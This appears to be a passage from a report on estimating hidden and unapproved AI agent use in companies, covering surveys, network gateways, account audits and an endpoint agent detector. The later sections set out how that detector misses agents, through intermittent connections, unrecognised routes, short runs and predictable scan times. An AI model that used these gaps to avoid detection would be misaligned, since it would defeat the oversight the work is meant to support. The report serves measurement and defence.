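Randomized response has a similar record. Across many studies, it raised reports of stigmatized behavior by 11 points on average, but in studies with independent evidence the estimates ranged from far too low to far too high. The formula can give a negative share, which in the example above happens whenever fewer than 30% of people answer "true". Part of the problem is that many respondents distrust the method. In one set of experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them fully anonymous, although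 more than 79% said they had understood the instructions. An elaborate procedure can also alert people to how sensitive the question is.

A simpler way to make answers anonymous may work better. Crépon and colleagues surveyed 8,385 young people in Egypt and asked whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Respondents marked an unsigned sheet, folded it and mixed it with others in a transparent bag. The results matched those of a list experiment and were about as precise as those of a direct question. However, researchers can't link a sheet to the rest of that person's answers. The study also had no independent evidence of what respondents planned, so its agreement with the list experiment doesn't prove that either method was right.

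### Answers and chat records from one research platform

The most informative study of hidden AI use so far is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which examined paid participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Many studies want a person's own answers, so a participant who has ChatGPT write them has some reason to hide it.

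In July 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,500 workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes (95% interval 8.7% to 14.3%). The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment, in which everyone reports how many statements on each of two lists are true of them, and the sensitive statement appears on one of the lists. This gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a wider interval (9.7% to 18.7%) even though four times as many people had answered. The difference between the two estimates could easily be chance, so the survey offers no clear evidence that anonymity made workers more candid.

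Sehgal and colleagues also had records of what workers had done. Weekly ChatGPT users had donated their chat histories in an earlier study, and 408 of them later contributed usable records of their Prolific work, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a worker was completing a study, then used a language model to assess whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer.

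AI had assisted with at least one submission for 68.4% of the workers, but with only 7,100 submissions overall, or 1.0% of the total. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of about 217 each, compared with about 7 for everyone else. Without them, the share of submissions that were assisted would have been 0.4%.

The survey's 14% and the records' 68% differ partly because the samples differ. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the surveyed workers. But even if none of the other workers had ever used AI on a study, 68% of that 63% would be 43% of all workers, three times the list estimate.

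Several other factors could explain the remainder. The donors were established ChatGPT users who had agreed to share private records, and they may have used AI on studies more than other weekly users did. Nearly half of them lived in the United States, while most of the surveyed workers were British. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain a term may have forgotten it or not think of it as help with a study. The model that classified the messages also made mistakes. It agreed with a human reader on 88% of the submissions in a test sample, and one false positive was enough to put a worker among the 68%. Some workers may also have concealed their use even in the list experiment. Because the survey answers and the chat histories came from different samples, there is no way to tell how much each factor contributes.

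The gap between 68% and 1% is easier to explain, because the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each. A worker with a 0.1% chance of using ChatGPT on each submission, independent of the others, would have an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750. The share of people who have ever done something grows as the record gets longer, even if the behavior becomes no more common. The share of submissions involving ChatGPT showed no upward trend in more than three years.

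The 1% figure is uncertain. About three quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have, so the true rate among donors may be higher. The rate for Prolific as a whole may be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

None of this evidence measures agents in companies, but it shows that the share of people who do something can be a very misleading measure of how much of it happens. Agents could make that measure even more misleading, since one person can leave several running all day. A survey can also miss the few people responsible for most of the activity. If 1% of a large company's staff ran most of its unapproved agents, a random survey of 200 employees would include two of those people on average, and none about 13% of the time.

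Researchers rarely caught the AI use by reading the finished work. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for the others. Instructions had clearly prohibited AI for 60 of the assisted submissions with a recorded payment decision, and researchers paid for all 60.

### Wording a workplace survey about agents

A company can avoid much of the difficulty by asking employees which tool they used and through whose account, then comparing the answers with its list of approved tools. It should not ask whether an agent was approved, because employees may not know and answering could mean admitting they broke a rule. A questionnaire on AI at work by the polling company Ipsos (2026) comes close to this approach. It names the main AI services, asks on how many of the past seven days people used each one, and asks whether the employer or the worker paid for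 the subscription. It also asks about AI features inside other products. For agents, the list would have to include coding agents and home-made scripts.

The central question can be the one suggested earlier, which asks on how many of the past seven days AI software acted for respondents without their approving each step. The answers should run from 0 to 7, with a separate "don't know". Asking how often is gentler than asking for a yes or no, and *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) took this approach with students. The scale needs to include zero so that the answers separate people who never use AI from those who seldom do. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organization, can't make this distinction because the lowest point on its scale was "Rarely".

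To find the heavy users, who matter most, a follow-up could ask how many separate jobs respondents gave to such software that week and whether any ran while they were away from the computer. Both are easier to remember than the number of actions.

A short introduction can make it easier to answer honestly, for example "People set up AI tools in many different ways, and the rules aren't always clear." Bursztyn and colleagues recommend fewer than 25 words and no moral language, since a long preamble draws attention to how sensitive the topic is. For the same reason, one plain sentence about anonymity is better than a page of assurances. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence for such introductions as mixed, so a company should test the wording on part of the staff first.

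The assurance also has to be true. Job title, office and length of service together will identify many people in a medium-sized company, so the survey should ask only for details the analysis needs. An outside organization should hold the individual answers.

It also helps to include an invented product among the tool names. Newton listed five fake AI tools to catch students who weren't reading, and the Ipsos questionnaire includes a "Threlma AI" that seems to serve the same purpose. This check matters most for rare behavior, because if 2% of staff claim to use an agent that doesn't exist, a finding that 3% use a real one is weak evidence of actual use.

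A company can roughly check what people report about their own AI use by also asking about their colleagues, if the question asks for a number: "Of the five people you work with most closely, how many had AI software do this in the past seven days?" If the answers imply far more use than people report for themselves, the company can't tell from the comparison which estimate is wrong.

Most companies are too small for a list experiment. With 400 employees in two groups of 200, and the same standard deviation as before, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. An anonymous ballot is more practical. Half the staff, chosen at random, could answer the central question in the ordinary online survey, and the rest on unsigned slips placed in a shared box. If 4% report agent use online and 12% on the slips, some people are probably hiding their use online, and 12% is the better starting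 estimate.

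## What network and account records show, from unapproved cloud software to AI

Network logs and account records capture use that people forget or prefer not to mention. Security teams searched them for unapproved software years before they had AI agents to look for, and that experience is a useful guide to how far to trust such records.

### From departmental spreadsheets to cloud services

According to Canale and Soulis, shadow IT is as old as end-user computing. Departments that couldn't get the software they wanted built it themselves from spreadsheets and small databases. At one reinsurance company, sales staff calculated damage ratios in an Excel system that depended on outside consultants. An IT services firm planned its projects with a home-made Access database. Its unreliable data led to serious planning failures and near misses.

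Cloud services made it much easier to use unapproved software, because an employee could sign up for ready-made software in a browser. According to Klotz and colleagues, the causes of shadow IT include slow IT departments, official systems that didn't fit the work, and the low initial cost of the alternatives.

The Excel and Access examples come from a study, cited by Canale and Soulis, of 27 shadow systems that German and Swiss organizations eventually discovered. The organizations shut down 4 without a replacement and replaced 11. They kept the other 12, handing 4 to the IT department and leaving 8 with the business units that ran them. So in 23 of the 27 cases, people still used some kind of software for the task.

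If agents follow the same pattern, organizations that discover one will usually start recording its actions rather than stop them. The hidden share of agent activity would then fall while the total barely changed. However, 27 systems is a small sample, and the researchers had asked for cases that the interviewees considered critical or revealing. The study also can't show how many systems nobody ever found.

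### Cisco's comparison of estimates with network counts

The best-known measurement of the gap between the cloud services IT departments know about and those employees use comes from Cisco, a network equipment maker. Its *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, a 2015 blog post, draws on network traffic from large companies in North America, Europe and Australia. IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while Cisco counted 730, about 14 times as many. Half a year later, Cisco's *Shadow IT Rampant Pervasive and Explosive* (2016) put the estimate at 91 and the count at 1,220. The post describes this as "up to 25 times" more than IT recognized, but the ratio of the averages is about 13, slightly lower than before.

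Some of the gap probably reflects different ideas of what counts as a cloud service. According to Channel Insider's *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns*, the 51 services included Salesforce, computers rented from Amazon and a payroll provider, all of which an IT manager would naturally think of. Cisco's network count also covered 92 hosting services and 71 financial services per company, including banking and tax applications. An IT manager might know that the finance department banks online but not think of the bank as a cloud service.

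Counts of tools, including Cisco's, are also poor measures of use. A company could overlook 679 of its 730 cloud services and still know about most of its cloud use, if most of that use is in the other 51.

The traffic had also crossed the companies' own networks. Where a company kept logs of it, the 679 services were on record, but nobody had reviewed the logs. In this report's terms, much of that activity was unreviewed rather than hidden, and a company could have found it without new technology.

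Later writers have made the evidence look broader than it is. Canale and Soulis write that a systematic review of 107 studies, by Klotz and colleagues, "concludes" that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT. That claim appears in the review's introduction, which cites a CIO.com news story for it. TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), a reprint of that story, shows that it was reporting Cisco's figures of 51 and 730. The review sorted research into causes, outcomes and forms of governance. It did not measure the amount of shadow IT, and 59% of the studies it covered were qualitative. The blog post, the news story and the review are therefore one piece of evidence, from a company that was selling a service for finding unapproved software.

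Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's similar claim about AI, that security teams are aware of roughly a third of their organization's AI use. The figure comes from customers of the vendor's own discovery product, so it needs the same caution.

### What this history can predict about agents

The history of unapproved cloud software suggests that employees will adopt agents before IT departments list them, that a list compiled from memory will be too short, and that organizations will keep many of the agents they find. It doesn't provide a multiplier for estimating the total number of agents from the known ones. Multiplying a company's known agents by 14 would apply a ratio for cloud services, which differ from agents in at least three ways.

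A home-made agent may be a nameless script, without the name and internet address that a cloud service has. Most cloud services in 2015 also did little until a person opened them, so the number of employees limited the amount of activity, whereas an agent can work all night. Agents can also create more unapproved software by themselves.

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show why this last difference matters. Let *S* be the number of unapproved tools in a given month, *A* the number of employees who adopt such tools, κ the number of tools each of them adds per month, and δ the fraction of tools that disappear each month because the organization removes them or people abandon them. For ordinary shadow IT:

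*S* next month = (1 − δ)*S* + κ*A*

If *A* stays constant, the number of tools levels off at κ*A*/δ. For example, if 100 adopters each add one tool every ten months and 5% of tools disappear each month, it levels off at 0.1 × 100 / 0.05 = 200.

Now suppose that a fraction φ of the tools are agents or call a model, and that each of these creates σ new tools per month without human involvement:

*S* next month = (1 − δ + σφ)*S* + κ*A*

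If φ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, then σφ = 0.04 and the total levels off at 10 / (0.05 − 0.04) = 1,000 tools. If σ is 0.3 instead, σφ is 0.06, which is more than δ, so the total never levels off.

These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that limits the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks, would eventually slow the growth. Still, the model is a good reason not to assume that unapproved agents will level off as earlier kinds of shadow IT could. To find out which case applies, a company could record whether a person or an agent wrote each unapproved script it finds.

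### How a network gateway identifies AI use

A network gateway is a checkpoint between employees' computers and the internet. The company routes traffic through it from the office network or through a small program on each laptop. For each connection, the gateway records the time, the device or user, and the name of the server at the other end. It looks up that name in a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog has more than 31,000 applications, with categories for generative AI and MCP servers, but its discovery tool can't identify an application that isn't listed.

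The server name alone doesn't show whether someone signed in with a personal or a company account. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic and read part of its contents to determine that or to count prompts.

Server names offer one clue about agents. A person using ChatGPT in a browser connects to chatgpt.com, whereas a program that calls OpenAI's models usually connects to api.openai.com. Netskope, a company that sells such gateways, reports in the 2026 edition of its *Cloud and Threat Report* that 70% of organizations connect to api.openai.com. But many of the programs that connect to AI services this way aren't agents. The next most common service, at 54% of organizations, was AssemblyAI, which is known for turning speech into text. An organization would be counted in that 54% even if its only program using AssemblyAI transcribed customer calls and chose no actions.

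The gateway also can't identify which program on the laptop opened the connection. If an approved application and an employee's own agent both call OpenAI, their traffic looks alike. Researchers have had some success distinguishing agents by the size and timing of encrypted messages. AgentPrint, a system Canale and Soulis describe, reached an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no missed agents and no false alarms. Such methods would be hard to use across a company because they need trained models for each agent and still don't identify the user.

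### Browser extensions and account audits

A monitoring extension runs inside the employee's browser, where web pages are already decrypted. It can record the site, the account, the text of a prompt and any uploaded file. It can also list the other extensions installed, which is useful because many AI tools are extensions. In LayerX data published in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), about 10% of users at companies with more than 2,500 employees had at least one AI extension, compared with almost 18% at medium-sized companies. A monitoring extension doesn't record coding agents that run in a terminal, or activity in browsers where the company hasn't installed it.

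In an account audit, the auditor looks for AI tools that have permission to use company data. When an employee connects a tool to their work email or files, a consent screen lists the permissions the tool requests. If the employee agrees, the company's account system records the tool, the user and the permissions in a grant, usually under a standard called OAuth. The auditor compares these grants with the list of approved tools. Reco recommends starting with tools whose grants show at least 60 days of activity, according to SC Media.

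Audits can find an agent that runs entirely on a supplier's servers, which neither of the other methods does reliably. But they miss any tool that never requests a grant, such as a chatbot that an employee signs into with a private email address and pastes text into. A grant shows only what a tool is allowed to do, so the auditor needs separate activity logs to learn what it did.

The table compares the three methods on cases that matter for estimating unseen activity.

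| Activity | Network gateway | Browser extension | Account audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot account on a work laptop | recorded if traffic passes through the gateway | recorded | missed |
| Home-made agent on a work laptop that calls an online model | connection recorded, program unknown | missed | recorded only if it has its own grant |
| Agent using a model that runs on the laptop | model use missed | missed | recorded only if it has its own grant |
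| AI on a personal phone or home computer | missed | missed | recorded only if connected to a company account |
| Agent inside an approved product | looks like normal use of the product | background work missed | usually covered by an existing grant |

Models that run on a laptop are hard to detect because the prompts never leave it, though a gateway may still record the model's download. TechIntelPro's *Netskope Threat Labs Shadow AI Risks Surge*, a summary of a 2025 report, states that 67% of organizations had users who accessed Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Many of them may only have read pages there, and gateway records don't show how often someone runs a model after downloading it.

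When an agent is built into an approved product, the supplier's servers often call the model, so the customer's network carries only the usual traffic to that supplier. DIGIT, reporting on Reco's research, warns that such agents can use permissions the product already has. The customer would need the supplier's activity logs to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. Finding agents that run on laptops requires software that searches the laptops themselves.

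### A falling share of personal accounts, but more people using them

Netskope's report covers its customers between October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%. These figures are consistent, since subtracting the overlap gives a total of 99% at the start (78 + 25 − 4) and 100% at the end (47 + 62 − 9).

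Netskope also reports that the number of AI users tripled in the average organization. For every 100 AI users at the start, there would then be 300 a year later:

| Accounts used | Start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Company only | 21 | 159 |
| Any personal account | 78 | 141 |

The number of people with personal accounts rises by about 81%, from 78 to 141, even though their share falls by 31 percentage points. People who also have a company account make up more than a third of the increase.

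If the number of AI users grew by a factor of less than 78 / 47, or about 1.66, fewer people used personal accounts at the end of the year than at the start. If that number doubled, the number of people using personal accounts would have risen by about 21%.

The growth factor is uncertain. Netskope's chart shows user growth at the median organization, while the account percentages may pool the users of all its customers. Most users in a pooled figure would come from large companies, and if AI use grew more slowly there than at the median company, tripling is too high. The calculation also assumes that Netskope's customers at the end of the year resembled those at the start. A rise of roughly 80% is a reasonable central estimate, but we can be more confident that the number rose than about how much it rose.

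Fewer workers use personal AI accounts than the surveys might suggest. According to Electronics Media, the proportion of workers who used generative AI each month had tripled to 15%. In a company of 1,000 people, the number of AI users would have risen from about 50 to 150, and the number using personal accounts from about 39 to 70. So roughly 7% of the workforce used a personal account in a given month, whereas several surveys had figures near a third.

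The survey and gateway figures are compatible, because the surveys include people who broke a rule once, the gateway misses personal phones, and many of Netskope's customers block some AI services. Estimates also vary widely by data source. In the browsers of LayerX's customers, about 30% of employees used AI in a given month, twice Netskope's figure, although LayerX's data are more recent.

These figures don't measure how much people used their personal accounts. Monthly prompts per organization rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000, so the average user sent about twice as many as before. If heavy users were the first to receive company accounts, much less than 47% of prompts may come from personal accounts.

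More recent figures suggest that the shift to company accounts has slowed. IT Brief Australia reports that 30% of AI users at Netskope's customers now use only personal applications and another 14% use both personal and company ones. The total, 44%, is only 3 points below the October 2025 figure. Unapproved use stopped falling around March 2026 and has since risen slightly. Most of the change since October 2025 has been from using personal accounts alone to using both, which a company that counts issued licenses would mistake for the end of personal use.

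### Counting conversations and counting tools

Akamai and Reco both published figures on unapproved AI in 2026, but they counted different things, so Reco's 80% does not necessarily indicate a far worse problem than Akamai's 47%.

Akamai found that employees held 47.11% of AI conversations under a personal identity and the rest under a company one. Some of the company-identity conversations used a work email address attached to a personal subscription. In its text, Akamai gives these as 14.4% of all AI conversations, but its chart shows 14.4% as a share of company-identity conversations only, which makes them about 8% of the total (14.4% of 52.89%). Adding them to the personal-identity conversations puts about 55% of all conversations outside a company license.

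Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) instead counts tools, and reports that 80% lack IT approval. If someone uses a personal ChatGPT account at a company that has approved ChatGPT, Akamai would count the conversation as personal, but Reco could still count the tool as approved.

A count of AI tools consists largely of tools that very few people use. In LayerX's data, each of the four most popular AI applications reached more than 20% of the average organization. Beyond the tenth most popular, the share fell below 5%, and by the thirtieth it was close to zero.

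Suppose a company has 30 AI tools, 6 of them approved, and its employees hold 1,000 conversations a month with them. If the approved tools account for 900 of the conversations, 10% of use is unapproved. If one unapproved chatbot accounts for 500 and the other 23 unapproved tools account for 30 between them, 53% of use is unapproved. The unapproved share of tools, which is what Reco reports, is 80% in both cases. The second case is realistic too, since an earlier Reco study attributed 53% of all shadow AI use to OpenAI's products alone.

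Reco's other headline figure, 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and midsize firms, is harder to interpret because it might count either different products or installations. If it counts installations, an extension that ten people use is counted ten times. Netskope found only 8 AI applications in use at the average organization and 89 at the top 1%, so 414 different products seems unlikely, although Reco also counts browser extensions and MCP servers, which Netskope may leave out. Either way, a company can't estimate how many agents it has by multiplying its headcount by 0.414.

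Use is concentrated among certain people as well as certain tools. In LayerX's data, the average user had 36 conversations, half of users had 12 or fewer, and the most active 5% had at least 144 each, so that 5% accounts for at least 20% of all conversations (0.05 × 144 / 36). Akamai claims that a small group of heavy users generates the majority, which may be true but doesn't follow from these numbers.

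A share of conversations is the better guide to the amount of unapproved activity, but it still concerns chatbots, and conversations vary widely. One might be a request for a synonym, while another might set an agent to work for an hour. Akamai lists agents among its top five risks but doesn't count them. Reco's report is about agents, but its most striking figures about them come from 500 MCP servers that developers had published online. Half of those servers could run commands on the host computer, which shows what tools are available to companies but doesn't measure how many companies use them.

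### What Microsoft's count of agents leaves out

Microsoft reports, based on records of agents, that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents in November 2025. It counted agents that customers had built with two of its products, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, which let people build agents with little or no programming. An agent was active if it was in production and had interacted with a user or run on its own at least once in 28 days.

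The count leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code, agents built with other companies' software, and home-made scripts. It also leaves out agents their builders were still testing, although a test version can read real files. A company counts toward the 80% if even one agent ran once in four weeks.

Because of these omissions, the figure is a minimum for how many large companies use agents. It is also a poor guide to the share of agents that are hidden, because Microsoft counted only agents on a platform that keeps records of them and had no way to count those most likely to be hidden. If a bank's staff built 300 agents in Copilot Studio and another 50 as private scripts, the bank would count toward the 80% only because of the 300.

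Customers also may not read these records, even though Microsoft has access to them. The same blog post warns that many organizations can't say how many agents they run or who owns them. If Microsoft published the number of runs per agent and the fraction of agents whose activity logs an administrator had opened, customers could begin to estimate the unreviewed share for this one family of agents.

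### How far to trust data from security vendors' customers

All the AI usage figures in this section, except Microsoft's count, come from companies that bought a security product. These companies differ from others in ways that could make the figures too high or too low for organizations in general.

These records could overstate how common unapproved use is elsewhere. A company may buy monitoring because it already has a problem, and companies that spend heavily on security may also have more technical staff who try new tools. The records also include private use. If an employee asks a personal ChatGPT account for a recipe on a work laptop, Netskope counts them as a personal-account user and LayerX counts the conversation as personal, even if they use only the company's account for work.

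Other features of these customers make the figures too low. Netskope reports that 90% of its organizations block at least some AI applications, which a company without a gateway can't easily do. Employees who know about the monitoring may also use their phones. If a gateway records 100 AI users, 47 of them with personal accounts, and another 20 employees use AI only on their phones with personal accounts, the true share with personal accounts is 67 out of 120, or 56%.

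A low count of policy violations can also result from missing controls. Half of the organizations in Netskope's data have no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications, so their systems may log few violations even if employees paste in a lot of confidential text. Netskope therefore says its count of violations is probably an underestimate.

For a company with no monitoring at all, I expect the downward effects to matter more for the share of AI users with personal accounts, since nothing blocks those accounts and the company may offer no alternative. The direction is unclear for the share of all employees who use AI. I found no published comparison with companies that aren't customers for either share, so a forecaster should widen the range in both directions.

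The vendors have a commercial interest in these figures. Netskope and Akamai sell controls on AI use, Reco ends its page by inviting readers to request a demonstration, and Cisco published its second comparison a week after launching a product that finds cloud services. This interest probably affects which figures the vendors choose and how they word them more than it affects the raw counts. Reco led with the unapproved AI tools rather than the finding that its customers had authorized 79% of ordinary online software. Akamai describes shadow AI as activity that security teams can't monitor, although its figures come from a product that was monitoring it.

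The fall from 78% to 47% that Netskope reports suggests that controls of the kind it sells are working. So although the fall also makes the problem look smaller, it isn't clearly an admission against interest that would make the figures more trustworthy.

The vendor's product had already recorded everything in these figures, so they don't estimate the hidden share. They are a better guide to what a similar company without the product would fail to record, but they mostly cover chatbots.

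A company that already has a gateway can use its own log to narrow down where unapproved agents may be running. It could list every work computer that connected to a model provider's API address in the past month, then remove those whose connections are explained by an approved application. Some of the remaining computers will turn out to have only a transcription script or a harmless experiment, and the method would miss an unapproved agent that shares a computer with an approved application. But in most companies the list is short enough to check by hand, and it covers the company's own employees rather than a vendor's customers.

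## Finding AI agents on work computers

Software on a laptop can identify which program opened a connection to an AI model and check what else that program is doing, which a network gateway cannot do. Security vendors call laptops and other work devices "endpoints", and several now sell software that searches them for agents. Canale and Soulis wrote an open-source Windows program of this kind, Agent Detector, and published a detailed test of it.

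### Why agents are harder to count than chatbots

Employees usually reach a chatbot by signing in to a website, so a company can count visits or accounts. An agent may run inside Python or a code editor, which developers use all day for other work. Some agents finish within seconds. Others look like several programs because they start MCP servers and command windows.

Anyone counting agents also has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft's security product Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type. By this rule, Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop is a single agent, while a developer with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on each of two laptops has six. This method works well for an inventory but measures activity poorly, since the agent in 15 folders may be doing more than the other six combined.

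Defender searches for named products, and Microsoft says it supports more than 20. It therefore won't find a script that an employee wrote. Canale and Soulis propose a field study to measure what share of unapproved agents aren't based on any product, but there appears to be no published figure yet.

### Six kinds of trace

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence an agent can leave on a computer into six kinds. The table compares the evidence left on their workstation by Claude Code with that left by a short Python script written to behave like an agent.

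| Kind of trace | Examples | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | program name, location, publisher | recognizable program | only "Python" |
| Running processes | commands that the program has started | yes | yes |
| Network connections | the service at the other end | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Installation | installed programs, editor extensions | yes | none |
| Configuration | settings folders, lists of MCP servers | yes | none |
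| History | Windows' records of past use | yes | none |

Of the six kinds of evidence, only processes and connections show what is happening now; the rest show what someone installed or used earlier. An ordinary software inventory misses home-made agents because it relies on identity and installation. A detector can find an agent of this kind only while its script is running.

### Behavioral twins

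A home-made agent has no recognizable name to search for, and Canale and Soulis argue that behavior alone, such as holding a connection open while running commands, isn't enough to identify one either. For example, an agent might contact a model every five seconds and run a command each time. A second program could do the same with an online catalog of software packages in place of the model. The second program is an ordinary script, but its processes, connections and timing are identical to the agent's. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioral twins.

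Each program *p* has a behavior β(*p*) and identities ι(*p*), the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). If a detector's verdict *f* depends only on behavior, then *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*) for any twins. If *a* is an AI agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector must either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the script.

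This is certain for exact twins, but real scripts and real agents usually differ a little. For instance, a model sends its reply as a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command just after the reply ends. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector measuring such timing might do better than the simple rules they tested. They argue on practical grounds that the name of the service is usually available on the laptop, and that reading it is easier than inferring it.

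Transcription programs and other ordinary software also contact AI services, so the name of the service isn't enough to identify an agent either. Agent Detector's main rule for home-made agents therefore requires evidence that the program communicates with a model and that it has started other programs that can run commands.

### The test

Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection open to a real AI service while running harmless commands. The agents used invalid keys, so no model replied and the agents did no real work. The test also included 3 AI components that aren't agents on their own, such as an MCP server with no model connected to it, and 9 harmless workloads. Three of these workloads closely matched the behavior of agents in the test. Five were routine developer tasks, such as downloading software packages, and the last was a script that had inherited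 an AI-related setting but didn't use AI.

For comparison, the researchers tried two behavioral rules. The stricter rule flagged any general-purpose runtime, such as Python, that held an encrypted web connection and had started a command window. The looser rule flagged any program that met both conditions. The table shows the results from five repetitions on one workstation with ordinary user rights. A program counts as flagged if the rule flagged it in at least three of the five.

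| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | All harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter behavioral rule | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Looser behavioral rule | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Besides the twins, both rules flagged an ordinary package installation. On the same workstation, the looser rule also flagged a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop, so in a company it would flag many computers with no agent. Agent Detector also reported all 3 AI components.

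The detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs each, so they barely count as found. One was an intermittent agent, which contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. When Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random moments, the detector reported it 15 times, or 38% (95% interval 23% to 54%). The agent had a connection open during only 18 of those scans, so most of the misses happened when there was no connection to find.

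The 38% may be a better guide to everyday performance than the 12 out of 12. Canale and Soulis note that real agents are often intermittent, whereas most of the synthetic ones kept their traces visible constantly. The main test also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when it is easiest to identify, but in normal use the detector scans only once an hour.

### How little the test settles

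The detection rate is the probability that a method finds an agent that is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports an agent where there is none. If the 12 synthetic agents were a random sample of all agents, the chance of finding all 12 would be *d*^12, where *d* is the detection rate. This chance is 5% when *d* is 0.78, so finding all 12 rules out, with 95% confidence, only detection rates below 78%. By the same reasoning, the chance of no false alarms in 9 workloads is (1 − *a*)^9, where *a* is the false-alarm rate. This is 5% when *a* is 0.28, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 28%.

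Even these limits are too favorable, because Canale and Soulis corrected the detector after it failed on some cases and then ran the same cases again. They report that an earlier version flagged one of the harmless workloads and a later one missed four of the agents. Without those five cases, the detector caught 8 of 8 agents and flagged 0 of 8 harmless workloads. The limits become 69% for the detection rate and 31% for the false alarm rate.

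The researchers also ran three agents separately to test the detector's known weaknesses, and it missed all three. One ran too briefly, one reached its model by a route the detector didn't recognize, and one ran in a part of the computer the detector couldn't monitor. With these three included, the detector would have caught 12 of 15 agents, with a lower limit of 56% on the detection rate. The rate depends on which agents are tested, and nobody knows what mix of agents a typical company has.

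Another problem is that the test measured false alarms per workload, but a company usually wants to know how many laptops have an agent. If each laptop runs 20 different workloads, and each workload has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, about 18% of laptops without an agent will be flagged. Canale and Soulis say their results show what each kind of evidence can detect and don't estimate rates for a company.

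### Correcting a count for misses and false alarms

Once a company has estimates of both rates for its own laptops, it can correct the result of a scan. Let *t* be the true share of laptops with an agent and *f* the share that the detector flags. The flagged laptops are those where it found a real agent plus those where it raised a false alarm:

*f* = *td* + (1 − *t*)*a*

Solving for *t* gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

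The correction uses the same algebra as Warner's formula for randomized response, with an unreliable detector in place of the cards. Epidemiologists use it to correct for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Suppose a detector flags 60% of the laptops that have an AI agent and 2% of those that don't. If it flags 12% of all laptops, the true share with an agent is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 17%. Among 1,000 laptops, about 172 have an agent. The detector finds 103 of them, misses 69 and wrongly flags 17 others, for a total of 120 flagged laptops.

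The answer changes a lot with the two rates:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True share if the detector flags 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12% |
| 78% | 0% | 15% |
| 60% | 2% | 17% |
| 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 38% | 0% | 32% |

If the false-alarm rate is 12% or more, the flagged laptops could all be false alarms. A negative estimate means the assumed false-alarm rate is too high or the detector flagged unusually few laptops by chance.

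The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the company scanned a random sample of 500 laptops, the 95% margin of error on the flagged 12% would be about 3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.58 widens the margin on the true share to about 5 points, not counting uncertainty about the two rates.

A company can remove most of the uncertainty about false alarms by checking each flagged laptop by hand. In the example, this leaves 103 confirmed laptops out of 1,000, and dividing 103 by the 60% detection rate again gives an estimate of about 172 laptops with agents. The detection rate is harder to establish because nobody sees the agents that the detector missed. A company can measure it by planting harmless test agents and counting how many the detector finds.

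It is better to correct the counts of commercial and home-made agents separately, because a scan may detect one kind more reliably than the other. Suppose a scan finds 90 commercial agents and 10 home-made ones, and that it detects 90% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. The organization then has about 100 commercial agents and 50 home-made ones, so about a third of its agents are home-made, compared with a tenth of those the scan found.

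### Why repeated scans help less than expected

Frequent scanning seems to be an easy way to catch more agents. If each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding an agent, ten scans would have a 99% chance of finding it. Agent Detector takes about 0.15 seconds per scan, so hourly scans use less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

The calculation is too optimistic, as the results for the intermittent agent show. In the main test, the detector scanned three times per run, at nearly the same moments in each run, and the agent also kept to a regular schedule. If each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, the detector would have found it in about three quarters of runs. It found the agent in three of the five runs with ordinary rights, but in none of five further runs with administrator rights. If the scans were independent, it would miss the agent in all five runs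 less than once in a thousand times. Canale and Soulis traced the difference to timing. The detector succeeded when its third scan started less than about 26 seconds into the run, just before the agent closed its connection.

An hourly scan could have the same problem with an agent that starts at a fixed time. For example, a scan at five past every hour would always miss a ten-minute job that starts at half past. Scanning at random times solves this, but doesn't help with an agent that the detector can't recognize.

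Suppose half of a company's agents each have a 76% chance of being found by a scan, and the other half have no chance. The first scan finds 38% of all the agents on average. Ten scans find almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the total never exceeds 50%.

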